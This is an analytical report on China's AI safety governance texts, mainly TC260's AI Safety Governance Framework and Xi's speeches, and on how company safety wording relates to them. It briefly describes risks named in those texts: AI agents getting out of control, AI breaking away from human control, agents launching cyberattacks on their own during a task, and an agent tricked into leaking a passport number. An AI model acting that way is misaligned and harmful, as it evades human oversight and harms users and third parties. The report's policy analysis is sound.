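# Chinese state AI safety documents and the safety language of Chinese AI companies

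## The documents, the bodies that issue them, and three explanations for shared wording

Since 2023 the Chinese party-state (the Communist Party and the government it directs) has published speeches, plans and technical documents that name the risks of artificial intelligence. These risks include false or politically unwelcome output, job losses, help with weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. The central text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a list of risks and countermeasures that a national standards committee has issued every September since 2024. Chinese AI companies also discuss safety in voluntary pledges, technical reports and executives' speeches, often using the same words as the state.

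Shared wording can have several causes. A company may repeat official language because its regulator reads its reports. Officials may have taken the wording from company engineers who helped draft official documents. Or the company and the officials may both have found it in a foreign paper. Outsiders learn little about what a company's engineers believe from wording the company only copied from its regulator, and a good deal more from wording the engineers supplied.

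### Who speaks for the party-state

The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body under Xi Jinping, sets overall policy. It occasionally holds a "collective study session", where an expert briefs members on a subject and Xi gives his views. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, the analyst Paul Triolo describes these sessions as a way for Xi to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. The first session on AI took place in 2018. According to ChinaTalk, it followed the 2017 national AI development plan and presumably served to explain how officials should interpret the plan. The second was on 25 April 2025. Outsiders know it mainly through an account by Xinhua, the official news agency, titled *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), in which Xi calls for new AI laws and for monitoring of the technology's risks.

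Leaders also make public statements on AI safety through Party meetings and speeches. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, called for "oversight systems" for AI safety. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* notes that the call appears in a passage on large-scale threats to the public, such as natural disasters. In his keynote at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai (*习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*), Xi (2026) asked governments to keep AI under human control at all times. Through these statements, which are not laws, leaders tell officials what to work on, and the officials then write the rules.

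Most of the rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and AI. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes it as one institution with two nameplates: a state regulator, and the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs. According to The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023), the CAC has more political clout than ordinary ministries because it sits under the Central Committee and outside the State Council, China's cabinet. Companies have reason to follow its rules. In 2021 the CAC opened a review of the ride-hailing company DiDi two days after its share sale in New York, then ordered its apps removed from Chinese app stores. A year later it fined DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. The CAC also takes part in diplomacy, and contributed to the Global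 AI Governance Initiative, which China presented at its Belt and Road Forum in October 2023.

The Framework comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. China's Standardization Administration formed the committee, as Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) notes, but the CAC guides its work on the Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC was in no hurry to add to its binding rules on generative AI and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

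TC260 drafts its documents with other organisations, including companies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors acknowledged in the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The official release notice for the third version, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two drafting bodies, one of them the CAC's own data and technology support centre, and mentions research institutes and companies only in general terms. Other TC260 documents have fuller lists. The foreword to *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), TC260's draft guide on the safe use of AI, names 22 drafting organisations, including six technology companies: Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant, Kuaishou and ByteDance's Volcano Engine.

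The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued its plan for AI standards, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), jointly with the CAC, the state planning agency and the Standardization Administration. MIIT also has its own channel to the companies through CAICT, a research academy under the ministry. CAICT produces frameworks for companies to follow, most recently in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance in industry. It also runs the secretariat of an industry alliance, AIIA, and CAICT's president is the alliance's secretary-general, according to the Chinese security news site Secrss. Through AIIA, 17 companies signed the voluntary Safety Commitments in December 2024. Employees of a state academy may therefore have drafted what the companies signed, which complicates any comparison of "state" and "industry"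 texts.

The youngest body is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight member institutions, including CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and found no clear sign that the association was a government office. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes it as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* nevertheless treats it as China's official counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its standing seems to come from its members. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits leading Chinese AI thinkers with creating it. In July 2025, CnAISDA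 hosted the WAIC session at which CAICT and other members released a revised version of the Safety Commitments.

### The main texts and their force

China has no single AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The article appeared on 4 November 2026, the day after an official of the planning agency promised faster work on a comprehensive one. For now, companies' binding duties on AI come from more general laws, CAC rules and mandatory standards. Some of those standards grew out of the Framework. Sheehan and Singer report that in January 2025, four months after the Framework's first version, TC260 drafted a map of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and that by October some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest by a national research centre for industrial security, reports that in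 July 2026 the standards authorities approved work on a mandatory standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions.

The Framework is guidance, and a company can ignore it without breaking the law. But Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use Framework 3.0 as a yardstick when they supervise companies, in an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). TC260's practice guides work in a similar way. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*, a notice from Europe's standards expert in China, describes one from May 2026 as a general reference that creates no new rules. Companies therefore have a reason to adopt official wording well before they are required to.

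Diplomatic texts address other governments. At WAIC on 26 July 2025, organisers published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and on the same day China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to an earlier issue of *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 China's legislature ratified the agreement to set up that organisation. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a further plan that the planning agency and other departments released at the next WAIC.

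Guidance and diplomacy sometimes overlap. TC260 writes in the introduction to its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) that the Framework's purpose is to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic text. The committee also published the Framework in both Chinese and English. Sheehan and Singer nonetheless judge the second version to be mainly domestic. It was launched at China's cybersecurity week, a week before the UN General Assembly, and the first version had already led to domestic standards.

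| Date | Text | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Foreign ministry, with CAC input | Diplomacy |
| June 2024 | Guidelines for AI industry standards | MIIT, CAC and two other agencies | Guidance |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Central Committee | Party instruction to officials |
| 9 September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Guidance |
| December 2024 | Safety Commitments | 17 companies, through AIIA | Voluntary pledge |
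| 25 April 2025 | Xi's remarks on AI at a study session | Politburo | Party instruction to officials |
| 26 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | WAIC | Diplomacy |
| 26 July 2025 | Revised Safety Commitments | CAICT and other CnAISDA members | Voluntary pledge |
| 2025 | Standards for labelling AI-generated content | National standards bodies | Binding |
| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 | Guidance |
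| 17 July 2026 | Xi's keynote at WAIC | Xi Jinping | Diplomacy |
| July 2026 | Plan for a standard on AI agents | Standardization Administration | Binding once finished |
| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Guidance |

### *Anquan* and loss of control

The Chinese word behind "safety" in these titles is *anquan* (安全), which also means "security" and appears in the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity". Translators render it differently. TC260 put "Safety" in the English title of its first Framework, while Xinhua, in English, reported a framework for "security governance". The official English title of the revised commitments, which Secrss reproduces, uses "Security and Safety" where the Chinese has *anquan* once. Sheehan and Singer explain that foreign researchers who speak of AI safety often mean extreme risks, while in China the word also covers protecting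 models against hackers and controlling politically sensitive content. A company that promises *anquan* may mean any of these, so anyone comparing the documents has to start from the Chinese text and work out which danger the writer means.

Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means AI acting outside human direction in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Policymakers still lacked a uniform definition in November 2025, according to Apollo Research's *Technical AI Governance*, and the Chinese word is also loose. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) applies *shikong* both to the behaviour of AI agents and to a single robot going wrong on a production line or in a warehouse. It describes the extreme case as AI "breaking away from human control" (脱离人类控制). The English version of Framework 2.0 also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical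 weapons. A company report and a state text can therefore use the same term for quite different dangers.

### Echo, shaping and common source

When a company and a state body use the same words for the same danger, the company may have copied the state (*echo*), the company may have influenced what the state wrote (*shaping*), or both may have copied a third party (*common source*). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that the Safety Commitments closely mirror the pledges that AI developers from around the world made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so a common source is plausible in China.

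Four kinds of evidence help distinguish these explanations: which text came first, how distinctive the phrase is, whether it also appears in foreign texts, and who sat on the drafting group. In an invented example, TC260 publishes a document in September requiring every AI agent to have a "dormant valve", a switch that puts the agent to sleep and that the agent itself cannot reach. In November a company writes in its safety report that all its agents have a dormant valve. This looks like echo, because the state text came first and two writers are unlikely to have come up with such an odd phrase independently.

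If someone then finds the phrase "dormant valve" in a technical paper that the company's engineers published in March, the company used it first, and echo becomes the weaker explanation. If TC260 lists the company among its drafters, shaping becomes likely, because the company had already used the phrase and took part in the drafting. If it doesn't, shaping is still possible, since officials read papers and companies can comment on drafts, but the evidence for it is weaker.

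Suppose the example also includes a Canadian paper from January that proposes a dormant valve and requires it to work within ninety seconds. If the company and TC260 both repeat the ninety seconds, the Canadian paper is probably the source for both. Shaping is still possible, because the company's engineers may have read the paper first and taken the idea to the drafting group. The wording would then have come from the paper but entered the state's text through the company. Another company that played no part in this might copy the phrase from TC260 the following year, which would be echo. Each explanation applies to a particular company and a particular phrase, and all three can apply to the same phrase.

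Publication dates can also be misleading. A company in a drafting group sees the text months before the public does, so its August report may echo a state document published in September. Outsiders would need the date of the first draft containing the phrase, which they often cannot find. Lists of drafters show who took part but not who wrote which sentence.

The test is of little use for stock phrases. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI note in the DigiChina forum on the 2025 study session that Chinese leaders already wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" in 2018 and that Xi used the phrase again in 2025. A company that uses it today could have picked it up almost anywhere. "Global public good" is a harder case. In the same forum, Scott Singer traces Xi's use of it to international statements, such as one from a 2024 dialogue of AI scientists in Venice. He may be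 right, but economists and diplomats used the phrase long before anyone applied it to AI, so the match alone is weak evidence of borrowing.

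## How leaders' phrases enter plans and standards

Chinese official writing is full of stock phrases that officials repeat deliberately. A *tifa* (提法, "formulation") is a wording that the leadership has settled on, and lower officials copy it exactly, down to the order of the items in a list. Copying is safe because the leadership has already approved the words. An official who paraphrases might seem to disagree, or not to have read the text. Experienced readers therefore pay most attention to changes, such as a dropped word or a new item in a familiar list.

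The Party also organises study of the wording. In July 2024, the day after the Third Plenum closed, the Party group that leads the national legislature met to study the plenum's decision. According to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), the group called the decision a "programmatic document" and told the legislature's staff to carry out the tasks in it. Two Party publishing houses then compiled a book of questions and answers on the decision, which the translation project Interpret: China has excerpted. Universities organise similar study on a smaller scale. In its study guide for May 2025, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) listed Xinhua's account of the Politburo's AI session third among twelve required readings for all staff and students, who could therefore learn Xi's phrases on AI without reading any regulations.

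### The leaders' texts from 2023 to early 2025

China's diplomats reprinted several of the main texts, some in both Chinese and English, in a submission to a United Nations commission (China, 2025). The oldest is the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which warns of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". The dangers it lists include terrorists and criminal gangs using AI, disinformation aimed at other countries' politics, biased algorithms and stolen personal data. It also calls on large countries to be prudent with military AI.

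One sentence of the Initiative asked developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The subject of the Chinese sentence is the organisations that research and develop AI (研发主体), so the Initiative made them responsible for keeping AI under control.

The Initiative also includes a trade complaint against countries that use "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to cut off AI supply chains. TC260's Framework 3.0 uses nearly the same words, with export controls added as an example, to describe one of its listed supply-chain risks. The framework thus treats a diplomatic complaint as a technical risk, although it has nothing to do with how an AI system behaves.

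China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) took the Third Plenum's call for AI "oversight systems" as a sign that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda, but noted that commentators had found few specifics in the decision as a whole. Other bodies filled in some of the detail, and Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes two examples from February 2025. The revised National Emergency Response Plan listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later, the Politburo held a study session on public security, where AI appeared alongside natural disasters, industrial accidents, and food and drug safety.

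The session of 25 April 2025 was about AI itself. Xinhua's summary gives Xi's remarks in six paragraphs, of which five cover matters such as basic research, chips, data, talent and foreign cooperation, and one covers risk. According to that paragraph, Xi said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", asked officials to speed up work on laws and ethical rules, and called for systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response.

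Xinhua's summary uses the word "controllable" (可控) in two senses, and a company that promises "controllable" AI could mean either. In the paragraph on chips and basic software, Xi wanted a system that is 自主可控, meaning controlled by China and not dependent on foreign suppliers. In the paragraph on risk, he wanted AI itself to be "safe, reliable and controllable". The summary does not mention AI escaping human control.

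### The Action Plan of July 2025

The Global AI Governance Action Plan came out three months later, and part of its opening comes from the April session. Both texts pair opportunities that are 前所未有 ("have never existed before") with risks that are 前所未遇 ("have never been met before"). The second expression is an unusual variation on the first, so the match is good evidence that the drafters worked from the April text. English readers cannot see the match because the translators wrote "unprecedented" both times.

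Another borrowed phrase changed in translation. In April, Xi said that AI "can" be an international public good, and the Chinese version of the Action Plan keeps "can". *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the official English version published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, drops the word and states that AI is an international public good. A year later, Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) quoted Xi's vision in English as "AI should be an international public good".

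Most of the safety provisions are in the tenth of the plan's thirteen points:

- Governments should assess risks promptly, manage AI by category and risk level, and build a system for testing it.
- They should share information about threats and develop emergency response.
- Data needs better protection while developers collect it for training and build models with it.
- Developers should follow secure development standards and make AI more transparent and easier to interpret.
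- AI services should be traceable, to prevent "misuse and abuse".

Other points also address safety. The fifth calls for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities and for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, which leaves room to withhold sensitive technology. The ninth calls for public bodies to regularly assess the AI they deploy in services such as health care and education. The twelfth proposes platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments.

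The plan omits several things that China had raised in 2023. It has no sentence on human control and does not mention military AI, terrorists or criminal gangs. It also does not mention loss of control or set a level of risk at which a developer should stop. "Controllability" remains only as a general aim. The plan leaves out the monitoring, warning and response series from April. The closest item is its request for emergency response, which uses a different Chinese term (应急处置 instead of 应急响应).

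The plan may leave out military AI and the sentence on human control because it is mainly about development. Most of its points concern topics such as infrastructure, data, energy and help for poorer countries. The organisers may instead have left out military AI so that many governments could accept the text, but that wouldn't explain the missing sentence on human control, which few governments would oppose.

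### The keynote and the action plan of July 2026

Xi raised human control again in his keynote at WAIC on 17 July 2026. In the second of four observations, which was about risk, he called for AI to be a "trusted tool" and asked governments to build a system of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". In 2023 China had made developers responsible for keeping AI under human control, and Xi now gave governments that responsibility as well. Near the end he said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people should improve their "measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控的措施).

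Xi's observation on risk was only partly about what AI might do. He also objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Two days later, in the commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), Xinhua explained this as a criticism of technical barriers and of politics in scientific cooperation.

On the day of the speech, the planning agency and other departments released an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, whose seventh part, of eight, covers safety. The Chinese text, published by the financial news outlet Yicai, is much closer in wording to the previous year's plan than to the speech. The safety part ends with the same sentence, about open platforms and shared best practices, as the tenth point of the 2025 plan. The 2025 plan calls for sharing information about threats in general, while the new one limits this to cybersecurity threats and drops risk testing, management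 by risk level, and traceability.

The new plan mentions neither loss of control nor human control. Its phrase for bad uses of AI is 误用、滥用 ("misuse and abuse"), as in 2025, while Xi spoke of 滥用恶用 ("abuse and malicious use"). The planning agency's staff seem to have started from last year's document and shortened it. Both the plan and Xi's speech must have been finished before he spoke, yet nobody made their safety language match. Officials copy leaders closely when they write about a leader's text, but they may reuse their own earlier wording when they update a text of their own.

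### A series that passed from Xi to TC260

TC260, by contrast, followed the speech closely. The table below breaks down three sentences, one each from Xinhua's Chinese account of the April 2025 session, the keynote, and principle 1.5 of Framework 3.0.

| Chinese | English | April 2025 session | July 2026 keynote | September 2026 Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 法律法规 | laws and regulations | in a separate clause, before the series | first in the series | first in the series |
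| 技术监测 | technical monitoring | first | second | second |
| 风险预警 | risk warning | second | third | third |
| 应急响应体系 | emergency response system | third | fourth | fourth |
| 筑牢安全底线 | build a firm baseline for safety | absent | present | present |
| 防范滥用恶用 | prevent abuse and malicious use | absent | present | present |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | safe, reliable and controllable | end of the sentence | in a later passage | absent |
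| 始终处于人类控制之下 | always under human control | absent | end of the sentence | end of the sentence |

In April 2025, Xi told Chinese officials to draft and improve laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical codes, and to build a system for monitoring, warning and response. The 2026 keynote asks all countries for a similar system, but adds "laws and regulations" as the first of four parts. The longer list of laws, policies, rules and codes appears later in the speech, in a passage on China's own record at home.

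TC260 then copied the request into principle 1.5 of Framework 3.0, which matches the keynote for fifty Chinese characters in a row, from "promote the building of" (推动构建) to "under human control". That is too long a match for two writers to have produced independently. A long sentence at the start of the preface, on "unprecedented" innovation and the "enormous power" of new technologies, is also Xi's. The preface promises to look for answers to the four "questions of our times" (时代之问), which it puts in quotation marks but does not list, so a reader has to know the speech to understand the reference. A line in principle 1.4 on coordinating countries' strategies, rules and standards is in the keynote as well, and Xi had said almost the same in April 2025.

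The origin of the original three-part list is less clear. The state had added AI to its emergency plan two months before the April session, and the list may have come from emergency planning, where monitoring, warning and response are ordinary stages in preparing for floods or epidemics. If so, the Politburo session gave authority to a list that emergency planners already used.

TC260 added a concern about AI agents. Principle 1.5 opens with a call to prevent "prominent risks", such as the behaviour of AI agents getting out of control (智能体行为失控). Xi did not mention agents, but the committee put his general sentence directly after this concern, which now reads as part of what he asked for.

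### "Inherent and derivative risks"

A second phrase seems to have passed from TC260's Framework to Xi. In the keynote, he asked governments to take seriously AI's 内生和衍生风险, which his translators rendered as "inherent and secondary risks". TC260 uses both terms to name classes of risk. Its first Framework, in September 2024, had a class of inherent risks (内生), and the second, a year later, added derivative risks (衍生).

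The committee can be the source only if leaders had not used the words first. Neither word appears in the 2023 Initiative or in Xinhua's account of the April 2025 session. They are also missing from the 2025 Action Plan and from two other diplomatic texts China submitted to the UN commission: the 2024 WAIC declaration and a plan for helping developing countries with AI. In these texts, leaders and diplomats wrote simply of "risks" or "risks and challenges".

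Experts did not yet have to use the pair either. In *全球人工智能治理趋势* (2026), a report prepared for the same conference, Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University also divided AI's dangers into three groups: technical risks, application risks and "spillover" (外溢) social risks. Xi used TC260's word for the last group when others were available, which makes borrowing more likely.

This match is still weaker evidence than the fifty characters, because it is only two words long and both are ordinary terms in Chinese technical writing. Xi may also have used them in the unpublished part of his April 2025 speech, before TC260 had its third class. If the phrase did come from the committee, it probably came through the CAC, which works on both the Framework and diplomatic texts. Its officials would have been natural people to ask for a paragraph on AI risk.

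The speech may then have affected the committee's English translation. In the contents pages of Framework 3.0, TC260 translates 衍生 as "secondary" in the chapter on risks, the same word Xi's translators used, but as "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures. Perhaps someone updated one heading after the speech and missed the other.

Xi's phrase became vaguer as it spread. TC260 defines inherent risks as flaws in things like models, algorithms and data, and derivative risks as effects on society, up to AI breaking away from human control. Xinhua's commentary repeated the phrase and gave "technology ethics, data security and regulatory systems" as examples, without indicating which were inherent and which derivative. TC260 counts data security as inherent and effects on ethics as derivative, and regulatory systems are not a risk class in the Framework.

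### Repetition and priorities

When TC260 copies fifty characters from a speech by Xi, it shows that its staff regard the speech as an authority and want readers to see them following it. Copying a sentence takes little effort, so it doesn't show that the committee or Xi now puts more money or people into keeping AI under control.

A topic's absence from the leaders' main texts on AI also doesn't mean that officials have lost interest in it. Human control appears in the 2023 Initiative, is missing from the April session and the Action Plan of 2025, and appears again in 2026. Yet Concordia AI reports that TC260's January 2025 map of technical standards included plans for standards on loss of control and a proposed guide to building "guardrails" against it.

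Unusual wording can be more informative. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven top leaders, made a new judgement about a particular danger when he called unrestrained international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI points out that top officials rarely give a specific risk this label, and that in finance, earlier uses went along with concrete government action. Ding also said that a driver can't confidently accelerate without working brakes, and in 2026 Xi used the image of a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. These two images add little because they restate the old position that development and safety go together.

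The small differences between these texts are more useful than the shared phrases for tracing where a company's wording came from. A promise to keep AI "always under human control" could have come from the 2023 Initiative, the keynote, the Framework or a newspaper. But a company that pairs the four-part series with a warning about agents' behaviour getting out of control has probably read TC260.

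## The Framework's risk categories and how they changed, 2024 to 2026

TC260 borrowed Xi's sentences for the preface and principles of the Framework. Most of the remaining text is a practical catalogue of risks. The Framework names and classifies risks, proposes technical countermeasures and adds guidelines for the people who should carry them out. A company's safety team can look up its type of product and find official names for the risks, along with ways to address them.

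### How the catalogue works

In version 1.0, TC260 listed 26 risks in two classes of 13. Poor explainability is one of the inherent risks, the flaws in the technology itself: if engineers cannot trace why a model gave a wrong answer, they struggle to correct it or to establish who is responsible. Application risks come from the way people use AI. TC260 sorted them into four groups:

- Cyberspace risks include fake content, leaks of office secrets and cyberattacks.
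- Real-world risks include faulty decisions in self-driving cars, and help for criminals or weapon makers.
- Cognitive risks include personalised feeds that narrow what people see, and "cognitive warfare" with fake news.
- Ethical risks include discrimination, upheaval in the social order and AI that people can no longer control.

The committee then proposed 21 technical measures, matched to groups of risks rather than individual ones. The six risks from models and algorithms, for example, share two measures, which are to make AI easier to explain and to follow secure development standards. This grouping leaves some risks unaddressed. The cyberspace group includes the use of AI for cyberattacks, but its two measures concern protecting models from tampering and keeping sensitive data out of unlawful outputs. Neither would stop a criminal from using a working model to write malicious code.

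The guidelines deal with responsibility, and Version 1.0 had separate sets for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the committee rewrote them a year later around the stages of an AI system's life. Version 3.0 keeps that arrangement, with guidelines for research and development, building and deployment, operation, and use. A company now has to work out which stages it is responsible for. For instance, a hospital that buys an AI system and runs it on its own computers has to read three of the four sets.

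| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Named risks | 26 | Nearly 30 | More than 30 |
| Main new entries | | Falling demand for labour, energy use, harm to learning and creativity, emotional dependence on AI | Four on agents, four on embodied AI, three on cyberattacks |
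| Dropped or moved | | Wider social effects moved from application to derivative | Model theft, adversarial attacks and data leaks, separate entries in 1.0, are now parts of broader ones |
| Grading of risks | General idea | Five levels | Principles in an appendix |
| Guidelines arranged by | Responsible party | Stage of the life cycle | Stage of the life cycle |
| Appendices | None | Include principles for trustworthy AI | Grading, agents, trustworthy AI |

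### Version 2.0: society, jobs and weapons

The derivative class in version 2.0 covers effects on society and the environment. Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as already having this class, but the text of 1.0 has only two classes, and this is not one of them. In 1.0, the committee put discrimination, social upheaval and uncontrollable AI under ethical risks. Part of the change in 2.0 was therefore to reclassify existing risks, but the use of energy and other resources was a new concern.

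The passage on work also changed in substance. In 2024 TC260 wrote vaguely that AI was changing "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". In 2025, as Sheehan and Singer point out, it was much blunter, writing that labour loses value as a factor of production, which leads to "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". It added that people who rely on AI tools may become worse at learning, research and creative work, and that users may grow emotionally dependent on humanlike AI.

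Version 1.0 already warned that AI could make it far easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Version 2.0 gave more detail on how this might happen. Sheehan and Singer quote its warning that extremists and terrorists could get the necessary knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers. They think the passage may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with military uses.

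They also cite one of the proposed remedies, which is to exclude sensitive data about these weapons from training. TC260 had proposed this in almost the same words in 2024 and kept it a year later, although its description of the risk had improved. The remedy doesn't fit the danger the committee had just described, because a model that retrieves a document while answering can pass on its contents even if the document wasn't in its training data.

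### Version 3.0: agents, robots and cyberattacks

By September 2026 many AI products carried out tasks as well as answering questions, and TC260 gave this as a main reason for the new edition. The preface mentions work assistants, personal assistants and phones with built-in agents. The application class in 3.0 therefore opens with four risks from agents.

An agent that books business trips could run into all of these risks. Its owner may give it access to the whole company account when it only needs to buy tickets, which TC260 would call a risk of identity and permission abuse. The agent may misread "the cheapest flight" and book one with two overnight stops, a reasoning and planning risk. A compromised hotel search tool may give it false prices, a tool-calling risk. And it may store a traveller's passport number and later be tricked into revealing it to a thief, a memory risk.

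The next four entries cover embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body, such as a robot. The first is faulty perception, which can result from an attack on the sensors or a sudden change in the light. The second is physical accidents, for instance in factories and during surgery. The third covers contact between people and machines, including robots that cross physical boundaries, emotional manipulation and unclear liability. The fourth covers groups of machines, where one robot's fault can spread through a warehouse.

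In a state television interview, the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained why agents and robots now have their own sections (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He said that in the internet age people carried behaviour from the physical world into the virtual one, but what agents do online now has consequences in the physical world.

The Framework had one entry on cyberattacks in 2024, about people who use AI to find weaknesses or write malicious code. It now has three. TC260 warns that AI lets people with little skill carry out complex attacks by describing them in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules may stop working. It also warns of agents that start attacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

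The inherent class grew less noticeably, from 13 risks in 1.0 to 17 in 3.0. The additions include false statements about real people and poor synthetic (computer-generated) training data. If developers mix such data into their training sets without checking it, errors build up and the model loses rare information. TC260 mentioned intellectual property twice among the inherent risks in 1.0 but does not mention it in that class in 3.0.

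### Grading a hospital triage assistant

Companies need a way to decide which of the more than thirty listed risks to deal with first. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) had already called for AI systems to be classified and graded, and tested according to their level of risk. Version 2.0 supplied three factors for grading: what people use the AI for, how intelligent it is, and the scale of its use. SESEC lists the five resulting levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

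Suppose a hospital installs an assistant that reads arriving patients' descriptions of their symptoms and suggests who should see a doctor first.

- **Application:** The use is medical, and a mistake could leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room. This pushes the grade up.
- **Level of intelligence:** The assistant only makes suggestions and a nurse decides, which keeps the grade down. It would rise if the assistant rearranged the queue by itself.
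- **Scale:** One hospital is a small scale. If a province installed the same assistant in 200 hospitals, a single fault could delay treatment for thousands of people.

"Considerable" seems a reasonable grade for the single hospital, and "major" for an assistant that runs a whole province's queues without a nurse. Someone else could argue that the single hospital rates only "moderate" because the nurse will catch most mistakes. Sheehan and Singer call the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and note that its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it. Here the health authorities would have to decide how much a nurse's supervision counts. Ten days after releasing 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

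In 3.0, TC260 made it a principle that a system's risk grade should determine how much protection it needs. Wen supports this in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an English version of his interview. He argues that there is no fixed balance between safety and innovation, so the strictness of the measures should depend on the specific risks that people find as they innovate.

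Companies can easily confuse this scale with the L1 to L5 grades for assistant agents in a guide that Xinhua, CAICT and other organisations published in June 2026. The guide's levels measure how well an agent is protected, so L5 is the best grade, while the Framework's fifth level is the most dangerous. In medicine, the guide also bars an assistant's advice on diagnosis and treatment from replacing a licensed doctor, and requires patients' private data to be strictly isolated. A company that advertises a "level 5" triage assistant is presumably using the guide's scale.

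### One risk from name to guideline

The maker of the triage assistant might add a speech-recognition plug-in from another firm so patients can describe their symptoms aloud. The plug-in could contain a hidden flaw that lets an attacker read the conversations.

In 2024 TC260 listed "exploitation through defects and backdoors" as an inherent risk. The corresponding entry in version 3.0 is "component safety risk" (组件安全风险), which is still classed as inherent. It covers development frameworks, software libraries and protocols, as well as the "skills, plug-ins and service interfaces" (技能、插件、服务接口) that agents call. These components may have defects, vulnerabilities or backdoors, or be poorly configured.

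As a countermeasure, TC260 asked in version 1.0 for attention to the security of the whole supply chain. Developers and providers should track software and hardware flaws and fix them promptly. Version 2.0 added a deployment-stage guideline to check third-party tools for vulnerabilities, which Geopolitechs lists as one of more than thirty such measures. This duty falls on whoever deploys the assistant, which may be the maker or the hospital.

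The maker could summarize all this in one sentence of a safety report: "We check third-party components for defects, vulnerabilities and backdoors before deployment, and we track and repair them promptly." Every part of that sentence has a match in the Framework, but this is weak evidence that the maker drew on the Framework, because a security engineer who had never heard of TC260 might write the same thing.

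The heading above the sentence would be better evidence. The plug-in comes from another firm, so few engineers would call its flaws an "inherent" (内生) risk of AI unless they had the Framework's categories in mind. A company that puts the problem under that heading has probably taken the classification from TC260, directly or through another document. The same is true of a company that lists skills, plug-ins and service interfaces in that order.

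Copying the sentence also doesn't show that anyone checked the plug-in. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre, which helped draft 3.0, told state television that China urgently needs regular professional testing for backdoors in open-source components, contaminated training data and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the other named drafting body, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. By Wang's account, some of the tests this system would need are still missing.

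### Space in the document and force in law

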